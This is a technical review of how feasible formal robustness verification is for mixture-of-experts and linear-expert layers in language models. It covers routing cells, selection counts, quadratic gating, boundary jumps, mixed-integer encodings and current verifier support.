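Schug compared sgatlin with four other feedforward layers using equal compute, training models of up to 4 billion parameters on a public collection of web text, books and code. The comparison was repeated at four amounts of compute, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Two of the alternatives were dense layers, one with GELU activations (a smooth relative of the ReLU) and one with SwiGLU. The others were the mixture-of-experts layer from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 16 experts and k = 2, and PEER, whose experts are also single neurons but have an activation function.

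The models were compared on perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 18 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. sgatlin was competitive at every budget, and Schug summarises the result as an improvement. He had tuned the training settings on a SwiGLU model, so they did not favour his own design. But these budgets are tiny compared with those of production models. The same number of operations can also take different amounts of time, since current chips are much better at dense arithmetic than at fetching scattered neurons.

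The more surprising result came from putting the activation function back. At the largest budget, with models of 1.2 billion parameters, every activation function made sgatlin worse:

| Version | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| No activation function | 18.19 |
| PEER's router | 18.30 |
| With Swish | 20.64 |
| With GELU | 20.84 |
| With ReLU | 21.09 |

The simpler neuron performed better by more than two points, which is a large difference. This matters for verification because designers usually have to give up performance to get a network that is easier to check.

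The nonlinearity in sgatlin comes from both top-k selection and the gate weights, so the experiment does not quite support Schug's conclusion that top-k selection alone provides enough nonlinearity.

### Selection and gate weights

Schug's statement about linearity is correct as he words it, because he takes the gate weights as given. Over a verifier's input set, however, they vary. If gᵢ were a constant, fixing the selected neurons would make the layer linear. In sgatlin, gᵢ is the neuron's raw score, which is itself a linear function of z. Writing that score as rᵢ · z gives

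output = Σ (rᵢ · z)(inᵢ · z) outᵢ.

Each term multiplies two linear functions of the same input, so the layer is quadratic once the selection is fixed. The full equations and code in Schug's Appendix A confirm this. The code multiplies each neuron's value by its unmodified score, and neither the scores nor the neurons have added constants.

Doubling z doubles every score, so the ranking and the selection stay the same. A linear layer's output would then double, but sgatlin's output quadruples. This means sgatlin is not conditionally linear under the strict definition, which requires the layer to be affine once the selection is fixed.

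Fixing the gate weights as well restores linearity, but it leaves a verifier with infinitely many cases. Although the number of selections is finite, the gate weights vary continuously. Each exact setting of them covers only a thin slice of the inputs, so a verifier that solved one linear program per slice would never finish.

All the scores in a layer depend on z only through the query, which has 128 numbers. In the 4-billion-parameter model, z has 896 numbers, so it can move in at least 768 independent directions without changing any gate weight. Because the layer is exactly linear along those directions, a verifier that split the range of the query would not have to split anything else in that layer.

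One of Schug's experiments shows that the gate weights carry information the model uses. In a small model trained on children's stories, he ran prompts of the form "The turtle was" with gate weights recorded from a prompt about a different noun. The prediction moved part of the way towards the other noun's adjective. The effect was moderate, but it means that anyone who froze the gate weights at convenient values and verified the result would be verifying a different model.

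None of the versions in the ablation had constant gate weights, so it is unclear how much of sgatlin's performance comes from selection and how much from multiplication. Multiplication could account for a lot. An sgatlin layer with its selection fixed is a small bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear maps of the input and has no other nonlinearity. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) cites work by Dooms and colleagues on bilinear layers, which are competitive in language modelling without any router.

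### Three kinds of layer, and the solver each one needs

The form of the gate weights determines what remains after a verifier fixes the selection.

| Gate weights | Layer for a fixed selection | Suitable solver |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Linear | Linear programming |
| Linear in the input, as in sgatlin | Quadratic | Nonconvex quadratic programming |
| Softmax of the scores | Smooth and nonlinear | Branch and bound on numerical ranges, to a tolerance |

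This assumes that the experts are linear. A standard mixture-of-experts layer belongs in the last row regardless of its gate weights, because its experts use curved activation functions.

In *The power of fine-grained experts*, Boix-Adsera and Rigollet (2025) study a layer with constant gates, which uses top-k routing but adds the selected experts' outputs with equal weight. One version of their model has linear experts and is conditionally linear in the strict sense. The inputs that share a selection form a routing cell, described by linear inequalities that require each selected expert's score to exceed each rejected expert's. The layer is linear inside the cell, so a linear program settles any linear output condition there. They built this theoretical model to study which functions such layers can express, and found that expressive power grows with the number of possible selections. Verification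 also becomes harder as that number grows, because each selection is a case to check.

Some top-1 routers would also qualify. If the layer applies the softmax only to the selected score, the gate weight is always 1. However, a constant gate weight makes the router hard to train, which gives designers a practical reason to let gate weights vary. Training usually adjusts weights according to how small changes in them affect the loss, but when the gate weight is constant, a small change in a score doesn't affect the output unless it switches the selection.

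With linear gates, the routing cell is still a polyhedron, but the verifier has to minimise a quadratic function over it. The function can curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, and minimising such a function is NP-hard in general, even over a single cell. Solvers therefore relax each product of a gate weight and a neuron's value. If both have known ranges, four linear inequalities enclose their product, with a largest error of one quarter of the product of the ranges' widths. When this error is too large, the solver splits one of the ranges in half, which halves the largest error.

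Splitting a product only reduces its error, whereas splitting a ReLU at zero removes the error completely. The search therefore ends when the property holds by some margin, but may never end when the property only just holds. Exact methods for polynomial inequalities exist, but they need too much computation for problems of this size.

Small input sets are much more favourable. Suppose a gate weight is 3 + a and the neuron's value is 2 + b, where a and b each vary by at most 0.01. Their product is

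6 + 2a + 3b + ab.

The linear part can change by 0.05, but the quadratic part, ab, by only 0.0001. Halving the input set quarters the quadratic part but only halves the error of an unstable ReLU centred on zero. For the small perturbations that current language-model certificates cover, a single sgatlin layer with a fixed selection is probably close enough to linear that a verifier could simply bound the remainder.

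The advantage weakens with depth, because each layer can widen the range of inputs to the next. The degree of the polynomial also doubles with each quadratic layer, so two layers compute a polynomial of degree four and 14 compute one of degree 16,384, even if attention and normalisation are ignored.

**Softmax gates.** The gate weights here are ratios of exponentials. With two selected experts, A and B, the layer simplifies to

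B's output + g × (A's output − B's output),

where g depends only on the difference between the two scores. In the earlier example with scores of 2.1 and 1.4, the difference is 0.7 and g is about 0.67. So the nonlinearity comes from one number per token, and a verifier can divide that number's range into small intervals. With eight selected experts there are seven such differences, and dividing them all becomes expensive.

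When a layer with softmax gates normalises over the selected experts, the weights are positive and sum to one, unlike sgatlin's raw scores. The output is then a weighted average of the experts' outputs. If each selected expert alone would keep "Paris" ahead of "Lyon" throughout the cell, any weighted average of them would too. For a single layer of linear experts, k linear programs can therefore prove this ordering without reasoning about the gate weights. If one expert fails the check, the result is inconclusive, because its weight may be too small to matter, and the verifier has to return to splitting ranges.

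### Linear at one input

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) shows how to convert an entire, unmodified language model into a set of matrices, one per input token, that reproduce its output on a given prompt. The relative error is below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The method works on models with up to 14 billion parameters and needs no retraining.

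The method writes every operation as an input-dependent matrix times the input, A(x) · x, and then freezes A at its value for one prompt. For example, the sigmoid part of the Swish function is 0.88 at x = 2, so the frozen version is 0.88x, which correctly returns 1.76 at that point. At x = 1, the frozen version returns 0.88, while the true value is 0.73. Its slope at x = 2 is 0.88, while the true slope is 1.09, so it is not the best linear approximation near that point.

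Golden calls the models "pointwise" linear rather than piecewise linear, and recomputes the matrices for every prompt. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), he says the matrices would be extremely different a short distance away. He adds that this matters less for language models because real prompts only use the embeddings of actual tokens.

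That may be a fair defence for interpretability, which aims to find the concepts that contributed to one prediction, but it does not help a verifier. For any nonzero input and any output, some matrix maps the input to the output, so finding an exact matrix for one prompt does not prove anything about other prompts. If the input set is a finite list of real prompts, running the model on each is simpler than computing the matrices.

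Schug similarly notes that the whole sgatlin transformer becomes one large affine map up to the final softmax if its gate weights, attention patterns and normalisation statistics are all fixed. This is the same freezing operation, so the map again holds only for inputs that produce exactly those values. The SwiGLU models that Golden studied also become linear when enough is frozen. Unlike them, sgatlin has feedforward layers that are quadratic over a whole routing cell when only the selection is fixed.

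### Replacing layers in an existing model

Balogh asked how much of the nonlinearity in trained models is needed at all. For each feedforward layer he fitted the linear map that best reproduced the layer's outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, put it in place of the layer and measured the change in perplexity. Replacing one layer at a time cost surprisingly little in the GPT-2 models and more in most of the Pythia models:

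| Model | Parameters | Cheapest layer tested | Most expensive layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | +0.4% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 405 million | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | +1.9% | +513% |

The GPT-2 Medium figures leave out the first layer, where the replacement was catastrophic.

Balogh then added a gate that routes each token position to one of two experts, the linear map or the original layer. The simplest gate compares a weighted sum of the entries in the token's vector with a threshold, so its boundary is a single hyperplane. Larger gates brought no consistent benefit. The best gates sent an average of 39.9% of token positions to the linear map across the layers of GPT-2 Medium and 40.9% across those of GPT-2 Large. In individual GPT-2 layers, gates sent 25–56% of positions to the linear map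 while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Perplexity fell slightly in 4 of the 23 gated layers of GPT-2 Medium and 11 of the 36 in GPT-2 Large.

The gate is poor at recognising which tokens need the full layer, with an accuracy score between 0.54 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. It still works because most positions barely need the nonlinearity. In one middle layer, using the linear map raised prediction loss by a median of 0.003, but by at least 0.45 at the worst 5% of positions. The word alone does not determine whether a token needs the full layer, since the words that needed it in one set of Wikipedia articles were mostly different from those that needed it in another. A verifier therefore could not look up in advance which tokens take the linear route, and would have to bound the gate's score for each position and prompt.

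When 40% of positions are linear, complete verification gets easier only where the whole input set falls on the linear side of the hyperplane. The other 60% still go through the original layer, which has 4,096 GELU units per position in GPT-2 Medium. If the input set straddles the hyperplane, the verifier has to check both routes, and the nonlinear one is as hard as before.

Layers that are linear for every input are more useful because they need no router or case analysis. Balogh replaced the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium with linear ones, one after another, briefly retraining the rest of the model each time. Perplexity was unchanged after five of the 24 layers were replaced, but 72% higher after twelve. Replacing five layers removes about a fifth of the model's GELUs, which would save a verifier some work but still leave nearly 78,000 GELUs per token.

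With longer retraining, a version with four linear layers had 13.5% lower perplexity than the original model, but a control retrained without any replacement improved by 14.8%. Retraining therefore probably supplied most of the gain, although Balogh takes the improvements as evidence that the original layers were harmful. A version with trained gates improved by 17.3%, more than the control, but its gates blend the linear and nonlinear routes instead of choosing between them. A verifier must therefore still handle the GELUs, along with a multiplication that the blending adds. The retrained models got worse at predicting fiction, by 20% in the gated version.

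### Linear experts as stand-ins for interpretability

Interpretability researchers train linear-expert layers for another purpose, to imitate an existing feedforward layer in a form that people can study. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, describe one such layer, which they call a MOLT. It computes

Σ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) × (UₜVₜx),

where each UₜVₜ is a low-rank linear map and φ is an activation function that sets most of the gate weights to zero. If φ is a ReLU, every active term is a linear gate weight times a linear value. A MOLT is then quadratic for a fixed selection, like sgatlin.

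Each transform in a MOLT has its own threshold, so it can switch on or off independently of the others, and the number of active transforms varies from token to token. In this respect a MOLT is closer to a layer of ReLUs than to a top-k router, although it has far fewer components to switch than a layer with millions of units. The best results on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, came from mixing a few transforms of rank 512 with progressively more of lower rank, down to 32. A related design, the Mixture of Decoders, uses full-rank transforms that share most of their parameters.

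Lindsey and colleagues compared MOLTs with transcoders, very wide sparse layers that serve the same purpose. With the same number of active components, MOLTs reproduced the original layer's output much more accurately. The smallest MOLTs outperformed transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In a separate 18-layer model, MOLTs also matched the original layer's response to small input changes more closely. The team presents these results as preliminary.

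The second comparison is more relevant to verification because robustness concerns those responses. But both measurements are averages over sampled text. A proof about a MOLT would carry over to the original model only with a proven bound on the difference between the two layers for every input in the set, and proving that bound means verifying the original nonlinear layer. Training the linear experts as part of the model from the start, as Schug does, avoids this problem because the verifier checks the same network that people use.

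## What a verifier gains and loses in a single routed layer

Verifying a routed layer with linear experts and constant gate weights takes one linear program per routing cell, so the amount of computation depends on how many selections of experts the input set can trigger. The drawback is that the layer's output can jump where the selection changes.

### Routing cells

In the standard router, each expert's score is an affine function of the token's vector x:

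sᵢ(x) = rᵢ · x + bᵢ,

where rᵢ is expert i's router vector and bᵢ is a constant. The router selects a set S of k experts when every expert u in S outscores every expert v outside it:

(rᵤ − rᵥ) · x + (bᵤ − bᵥ) > 0.

Each inequality holds on one side of a flat boundary in the input space. With N experts, there are k(N − k) inequalities. The routing cell of S is the region where all of them hold, so it is a convex polyhedron.

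*Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (Su, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines the cell differently, as the region where S has the highest total score of any set of k experts. With 64 experts and k = 6, there are 74,974,367 other sets. But S only needs to be compared with those that differ from it by one expert, because the inequality for a larger swap is a sum of inequalities for single swaps. That leaves 6 × 58 = 348 comparisons. Adding one variable t reduces these to 64 inequalities, which require every selected score to be at least t and every rejected score to be at most t.

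To check that "Paris" outscores "Lyon", the verifier solves one linear program, which minimises the score difference over the part of the cell that lies in the input set. Checking that "Paris" outscores every other token in the vocabulary takes one linear program per rival token.

A routed layer needs a rule for ties, and *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed priority order. A verifier can count a tied input as part of both neighbouring cells. This keeps proofs sound, but the verifier should run the real layer on any counterexample that lies exactly on a tie.

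Softmax gate weights leave the cells unchanged, as Su and colleagues note, because the softmax preserves the order of the scores. Some newer routers change the cells. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes K3, a model that passes each score through a sigmoid, adds a separate correction for each expert and selects the 16 experts with the highest results out of 896. If two experts have different corrections, the boundary between them is generally curved, and the region on one side is not convex. A linear program is then no longer exact, although a verifier could still enclose the curve between straight lines.

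### How many cells a layer can have

Top-1 routing gives at most N cells, one per expert. Top-k routing gives at most "N choose k" cells, the number of ways to pick k experts out of N. The table's last column gives the number of unstable ReLUs that would have about as many activation patterns.

| Router | Possible selections | Equivalent unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 experts, k = 1 | 64 | 6 |
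| 64 experts, k = 6 | 74,974,368 | 26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B: 32 experts, k = 4 | 35,960 | 15 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B: 128 experts, k = 8 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 40 |
| K3: 896 experts, k = 16 | 7 × 10³³ | 112 |

An ordinary feedforward layer can have thousands of ReLUs, and 4,096 ReLUs allow up to 10¹²³³ on/off patterns. Routing alone creates far fewer cases for a verifier to check, even in K3. The verifier does not get the full benefit in the three real models in the table, because their experts contain activation functions.

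Su and colleagues regard a large number of regions as a strength because it lets a model express more complicated functions. In one example, they compare three layers that each take five inputs and use 20 ReLUs per token. The dense layer has up to 21,700 linear regions. A top-1 layer with 16 experts has up to 16 times as many, and for a top-4 layer they calculate 1,820 times as many, or 39,494,000. With linear experts, the same routers would have at most 16 and 1,820 cells, both fewer than the dense layer's maximum number of regions.

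Whether every selection of experts can occur depends on the input dimension. If the input is a single number x and the router adds no constants, the ranking of the experts is the same for every positive x and reversed for every negative x, so at most two selections can occur, however many experts there are. This is a counterexample to Su and colleagues' claim that some choice of router weights always makes every selection occur, which they state without any condition on the input dimension.

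The input needs at least 2k dimensions. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, derive the same threshold for a language model's output layer, where they ask whether k equally likely next tokens can be any k tokens in the vocabulary. For a router, a short construction shows that 2k dimensions are enough. Number the experts t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give expert t the router vector (t, t², …, t²ᵏ). To select a set S, take the polynomial

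−(t − j₁)²(t − j₂)² … (t − jₖ)²,

where j₁ to jₖ are the members of S. It is zero for the members and negative for everyone else. Use its coefficients as the input x, leaving out the constant term, which would shift every score equally. The members of S then have the highest scores. For k = 1 and S = {2}, this gives x = (4, −1), and experts 1, 2 and 3 score 3, 4 and 3.

The coefficient of the highest power is always −1, so a router with added constants can absorb that term and needs only 2k − 1 dimensions. With fewer dimensions and at least 3k experts, some selections can never occur. The top-4 layer in the example from Su and colleagues has five inputs but would need seven to allow every selection, so its true maximum is below 39,494,000.

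The 64 experts form 2,016 pairs. In two dimensions, each pair's scores tie along one line, and these lines cut the plane into at most 2,033,137 pieces. Fewer than 3% of the 74,974,368 selections can therefore occur.

Language models have no such restriction, because their token vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries. K3's router, for example, scores 896 experts from a vector of 7,168 numbers. When there are more dimensions than experts, the router vectors are typically linearly independent, so for every possible list of scores, some input produces it. For a model of realistic size, the verifier therefore has to rely on the input set being small.

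### Product keys allow far fewer selections

The sgatlin layer has many more experts than the models in the table, but its product keys rule out most selections, because each neuron's score is the sum of a row score and a column score.

If the rows and columns are each sorted from highest score to lowest, the selected neurons form a staircase in one corner of the grid. For example, if the layer selects the neuron in row 3 and column 2, it must also select every neuron in rows 1 to 3 and columns 1 to 2, because none of them has a lower row score or column score. In a 3-by-3 grid with k = 2, the two selected neurons must share a row or a column, which rules out 18 of the 36 pairs.

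Now take one million neurons in a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, with k = 8. Without the staircase rule there are about 2.5 × 10⁴³ selections. Eight neurons can form 22 staircase shapes. A shape with r rows and c columns allows at most 1,000^(r + c) selections, since naming its rows and columns in order determines the set. The largest possible value of r + c is 9, which the eight shapes made of one row and one column reach (a single straight line of neurons counts as such a shape). The other 14 shapes use at most 8. The total is below

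8 × 10²⁷ + 14 × 10²⁴,

which is less than 10²⁸. This bound counts many sets several times, because swapping two rows of equal length in the staircase gives the same set. Without the repeats, about 2.5 × 10²⁵ selections remain.

In Schug's design for a 4-billion-parameter model, each channel has 10,000 neurons, and the staircase rule reduces the number of possible selections per channel from about 10²⁷ to fewer than 10¹⁷. With 16 channels, a layer has fewer than 10²⁷² combined selections. A standard feedforward layer four times as wide as this model's token vectors would have 3,584 ReLUs and up to 10¹⁰⁷⁹ on/off patterns. Although 10²⁷² is far smaller, it is still far too many cells to enumerate, and each cell needs a quadratic solver.

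### Two tests that need no search

For a small input set, a verifier may not have to enumerate anything. Suppose the set is a box in which each entry of x can move by at most e from a starting point x⁰. The gap between the scores of a selected expert u and a rejected expert v is affine, so the worst-case formula for a linear network applies. The selection stays fixed over the whole box if, for every such pair,

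sᵤ(x⁰) − sᵥ(x⁰) > e × ‖rᵤ − rᵥ‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. With 64 experts and k = 6, the verifier evaluates this formula 348 times.

If the selection is fixed and the gates are constant, the difference between the two output scores is an affine function c · x + d over the whole box. It stays positive exactly when

c · x⁰ + d > e × ‖c‖₁.

Together, the two tests are decisive for one layer. If the selection is fixed and the output test fails, the corner of the box that minimises the difference is a real counterexample. Deeper in a network, a layer's possible inputs rarely form a box, so the verifier has to enclose them in one. Passing both tests is then still a proof, but failing either is inconclusive.

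This example uses a top-1 layer with three experts, two inputs and the starting point (1, 1). The output column gives each expert's "Paris" score minus its "Lyon" score.

| Expert | Router score | Score at (1, 1) | Output | Output at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2x₁ + x₂ | 3 | x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 | 1 |
| B | 2x₁ + 0.8x₂ | 2.8 | x₁ | 1 |
| C | −x₁ + 3x₂ | 2 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |

The router selects A. Expert B scores 0.2 lower, but its router vector differs from A's by (0, 0.2), which has an l1 norm of 0.2, so B cannot catch up until e reaches 1. Expert C scores 1 lower, but its vector differs from A's by (3, −2), which has an l1 norm of 5, so C can catch up at e = 0.2. The runner-up is not always the expert that can catch up at the smallest e.

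In this example, the router margin (the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest rejected score) is 0.2. Dividing it by the largest norm, 5, gives a cruder test that guarantees that the selection stays fixed only up to e = 0.04. Checking each pair separately takes very little extra work and gives a limit five times as large.

At e = 0.1 the selection is fixed, and A's output is at least 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7, so the property holds.

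### When the selection can change

At e = 0.3 the selection test fails because C can overtake A. B cannot, since A leads it by at least 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.14 everywhere in the box, so the verifier has to check only A and C. Over the whole box, A's output is at least 0.1 and C's is at least 0.4, which proves the property without finding the boundary between their cells. If either bound had been negative, a linear program restricted to that expert's cell could have tightened it. For C, the linear program raises the bound from 0.4 to 0.75.

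The property first fails at e = 1/3, where A's output can reach zero. A verifier that required a fixed selection would have certified the property only up to e = 0.2.

The same pruning works for any k. The router never selects an expert that at least k others outscore throughout the input set, and it always selects an expert that outscores at least N − k others throughout the set. The remaining experts are undecided and play the same role as unstable neurons in a ReLU network. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and k = 6. If the router always selects four of them and five others are undecided, two of those five must fill the remaining places, so at most ten of the 75 million possible selections remain.

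A verifier benefits when prompts lie far from cell boundaries, because the selection of experts is then stable around each prompt. Su and colleagues treat a similar state as a defect. They call a router saturated when all its data lie more than some distance from every cell boundary, and they link saturation to models that use the same few experts for everything. A model can combine stable selection with the use of many experts if different prompts fall deep inside different cells.

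### Jumps at cell boundaries

In the three-expert example, suppose C's output were x₁ − x₂ instead. At the point (0.8, 1.2), A and C tie with scores of 2.8. A's output there is 1.2 and C's is −0.4, so the layer's output drops by 1.6 when the router switches from A to C. At the nearby input (0.79, 1.21), the router selects C, the output is −0.42 and "Lyon" wins. The property holds for every e below 0.2 and fails immediately above it, even though the output on A's side of the boundary is far from zero. A better verifier would not help, because the layer itself is not robust there.

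A ReLU is continuous, so a verifier can tighten its bounds by splitting the inputs into smaller boxes. If a ReLU's input ranges from −δ to δ, the largest error of the triangle relaxation is δ/2, which shrinks as the boxes do. The routed layer's output, however, jumps at the boundary between A and C. Any box that straddles this boundary, however small, contains inputs with outputs near 1.2 and inputs with outputs near −0.4, so any sound range for it is at least 1.6 wide.

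To remove the gap, the verifier has to split along the boundary itself. The layer is affine on each side of the split s_A ≥ s_C, so it needs no relaxation there. Splitting the input region into boxes works well for networks with few inputs, but some boxes still straddle each such boundary. Those boxes do no harm if both experts satisfy a linear output condition near the boundary, because every value between two acceptable outputs is also acceptable. If more nonlinear layers follow, however, the relaxation passes on blends that the real layer never produces, such as half of A's output plus half of C's, and a later layer may turn these into unacceptable outputs.

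Varying gate weights make the jump smaller but don't remove it. In the earlier softmax example with k = 2, suppose A scores 2.0 while B and C tie at 1.1. Whichever of B and C the router selects has a gate weight of about 0.29, so when the router switches between them, the output jumps by about 0.29 times the difference between their outputs. In sgatlin, that difference is multiplied by the raw tied score instead.

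Jumps also make rounding errors more dangerous. When two scores nearly tie, an error in the last digit can change the selection and move the output by the full size of the jump. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 verification competition, a tool kept its points for a counterexample if the reference run missed a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, but that counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. That tolerance suits continuous networks, where rounding usually has a small effect on the output. For a routed layer, a verifier would do better to require a minimum router margin or to check both selections when the scores are too close.

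### Encoding top-k selection for a solver

One way to obtain a complete verifier for a routed layer is to hand the selection to a mixed-integer solver, which handles linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Give each expert i a variable zᵢ that is 1 if the router selects it and 0 otherwise, and add a threshold t:

z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N = k

sᵢ ≥ t − M(1 − zᵢ)

sᵢ ≤ t + Mzᵢ

M is large enough to keep an inequality from constraining the expert's score. If zᵢ is 1, the first inequality forces the score to be at least t and the second has no effect. If zᵢ is 0, the second forces the score to be at most t and the first has no effect.

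The solver also needs each expert's contribution yᵢ, which is its output Eᵢ(x) if the router selects it and zero if not. If the verifier knows that Eᵢ(x) lies between L and U, four linear inequalities express this exactly:

Lzᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ Uzᵢ

Eᵢ(x) − U(1 − zᵢ) ≤ yᵢ ≤ Eᵢ(x) − L(1 − zᵢ)

For a layer with 64 linear experts and constant gates, this encoding needs 64 integer variables, while a standard encoding of a ReLU layer needs one for every unstable neuron. If the property concerns the difference between two output scores and no nonlinear layer follows, each yᵢ can be a single number. Otherwise, the encoding must repeat the inequalities for every entry of the output vector.

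This encoding gives a weak bound before any splitting, when the solver allows the variables to take fractional values. With two experts, k = 1 and an M at least as large as the biggest gap between their scores, the solver can set both variables to one half at any input, even when one expert clearly wins. Calculating the smallest valid M from the score ranges reduces this problem.

Alternatively, branch and bound can split on score comparisons. One subproblem gets the condition sᵤ ≥ sᵥ and the other gets sᵥ ≥ sᵤ. Each is a linear inequality, so a verifier can add a multiple of it to its bound, as β-CROWN does for a split ReLU.

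Splitting on whether the router selects a particular expert is more awkward, because the region of inputs for which it does need not be convex. Su and colleagues illustrate this with three experts and k = 2. The router selects expert 1 whenever expert 1 outscores expert 2 or expert 3, so the region is a union of two overlapping half-spaces and has an inward corner.

Comparison splits can also be inefficient, because they can cut one cell into several pieces. With three experts and k = 1, a verifier might first compare A with B and then compare the winner with C. That produces four subproblems for three cells, because C can win on both sides of the first split. For top-1 routing, creating one subproblem per undecided expert is simpler. For larger k, there may be too many selections to create a subproblem for each one at once, and comparisons let the verifier prune many of them together. Nobody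 seems to have measured which method is faster on a routed layer.

### What current tools support

Existing verifiers have most of the parts needed to verify a mixture of experts, but nobody appears to have published a run of a complete verifier on one. None of the benchmarks in the 2026 competition contains a mixture of experts. Wang and colleagues compare their method with several kinds of earlier certification work, including solver-based verification, and do not describe any of it as handling computation paths that change with the input.

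The closest case in the competition is the database index in the NN4Sys benchmark, whose designers replaced the switch between networks with one larger network. A proof about the replacement may not hold for the original system. If the original system's output jumps where it switches networks, no ReLU network can reproduce it exactly, because ReLU networks are continuous.

Verifiers differ in the operations they support, as the 13 tool descriptions reproduced by Ladner and colleagues show. Bright accepts only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. Agate could not handle operations whose output shape depends on the input, which may affect some implementations of routing. α,β-CROWN accepts general computation graphs and many nonlinear functions. None of the descriptions mentions top-k selection.

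Verifiers can already handle some functions with jumps. The competition also includes traffic-sign classifiers whose activation function jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and PyRAT supports the floor function, which jumps at every whole number. A routed layer with constant gates could in principle be rebuilt from step functions like these and ReLUs. One step function per pair of experts would record which of the two scores higher. Counting how many others each expert outscores would determine whether it is in the top k, and two ReLUs per output would then pass on or block that expert's contribution. With 64 experts this takes 2,016 pairwise comparisons, and the relaxations would probably be loose, so direct support for top-k selection looks more promising.

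The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, also makes such queries easier to write. Unlike version 1.0, it can express linear constraints between variables, as well as properties that involve several networks. A user could therefore submit one query per routing cell, with the score comparisons as conditions on the input and only the selected experts as the network. A layer with 64 linear experts, top-1 routing and constant gates would need 64 small linear queries per output condition.

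Wang and colleagues' *CertMoE*, the only published certification method for routed language models, gives a probabilistic guarantee. It first runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the prompt to estimate how often each expert is selected. From these estimates, it certifies that the selection stays within a larger pool of experts when up to a given number of tokens change. It then restricts the model to that pool and certifies the restricted model's answer, again by voting over masked copies. A larger pool is easier to certify, but in their experiments an overly permissive pool led to more certificates that attacks could break. The procedure takes about twice as long as ordinary smoothing.

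*CertMoE* counts how many tokens use each expert and keeps a pool of the most popular ones, which avoids checking each token's selection. A token in the original model can therefore use an expert outside the pool. The deterministic test for undecided experts also produces a pool, but this pool includes every expert that a token could select anywhere in the input set. The test takes only a few thousand formula evaluations per token.

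## How routing patterns multiply with depth and sequence length

A routed model selects experts separately in every layer and at every token position, so the numbers of possible selections multiply. With top-1 routing among N experts, a model with L routed layers and T token positions has up to

N^(L × T)

routing patterns. Three experts, two layers and four tokens already allow 3⁸ = 6,561. With top-k routing, "N choose k" takes the place of N.

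### How cells combine

Suppose for now that everything between the routed layers is linear, which leaves out attention and normalisation. Suppose also that the experts are linear and the gate weights constant. Once a verifier fixes the selection in the first layer, that layer computes an affine function A₁x + c₁ of the model's input x. An expert in the second layer with router vector r and constant b then has the score

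r · (A₁x + c₁) + b,

which is again affine in x. The score comparisons in the second layer are therefore linear inequalities on the original input, and the same argument works for every later layer. Each routing pattern therefore corresponds to one convex polyhedron of inputs, possibly an empty one, and takes one linear program per output condition, just as a cell does in a single layer.

The number of patterns makes verification difficult, although the linear program for each pattern is small. If 27 layers each select 6 of 64 experts, the pattern for one token requires 27 × 348 = 9,396 score comparisons, which a solver can handle easily.

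### The count for real models

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* lists the layers and experts of three real models, enough to calculate how many patterns their routers allow. The table also includes Schug's 4-billion-parameter design for sgatlin and a ReLU network with the shape of GPT-2 small.

| Model | Layers | Choices per layer | Patterns per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 4 of 32 experts | 2^363 |
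| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 6 of 64 experts | 2^706 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 8 of 128 experts | 2^1,938 |
| sgatlin, 4 billion parameters | 14 | fewer than 10²⁷² selections | below 2^12,650 |
| GPT-2 small with ReLUs | 12 | 3,072 on/off choices | 2^36,864 |

(DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two experts per layer that run for every token. They add no choices.)

DeepSeek-V2-Lite's exponent is about one fiftieth of the ReLU network's, although it is a much larger model. The exponent for sgatlin is only about four times smaller than that of a ReLU network of the same shape, which would have 50,176 on/off choices per token.

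Enumerating the routing patterns remains impossible in every case. A verifier that had solved a billion linear programs per second since the Big Bang would have finished about 2^88 of them, enough to cover three of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 27 layers at a single token position.

The exponent also grows in proportion to the number of tokens in the prompt. A 100-token prompt allows about 2^70,600 routing patterns in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. With 53 or more tokens, the routed model has more patterns than the ReLU network has for one token.

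Causal attention limits this growth because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Changing a token can therefore alter the routing only at that position and later ones. A fixed instruction at the start of a prompt adds no cases, because the verifier can compute its routing once. If only the 91st of 100 tokens can change, routing can change at only ten positions, and the exponent falls from 70,600 to about 7,060. In the last layer, only the final position's selection affects the next-token prediction, which removes nine more selections. Causal attention doesn't reduce the number of cases for a property that lets every embedding move slightly, as in the "Paris" and "Lyon" example, because routing can then change at every position.

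Far fewer patterns may occur in practice. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) recorded the path of each of 7.18 million tokens, meaning the top-scoring expert in each layer. Their model had 24 layers with 16 experts each, which allows 16²⁴, or about 10²⁹, paths. They observed 6.26 million different paths and concluded that tokens cluster into a small fraction of the possible ones.

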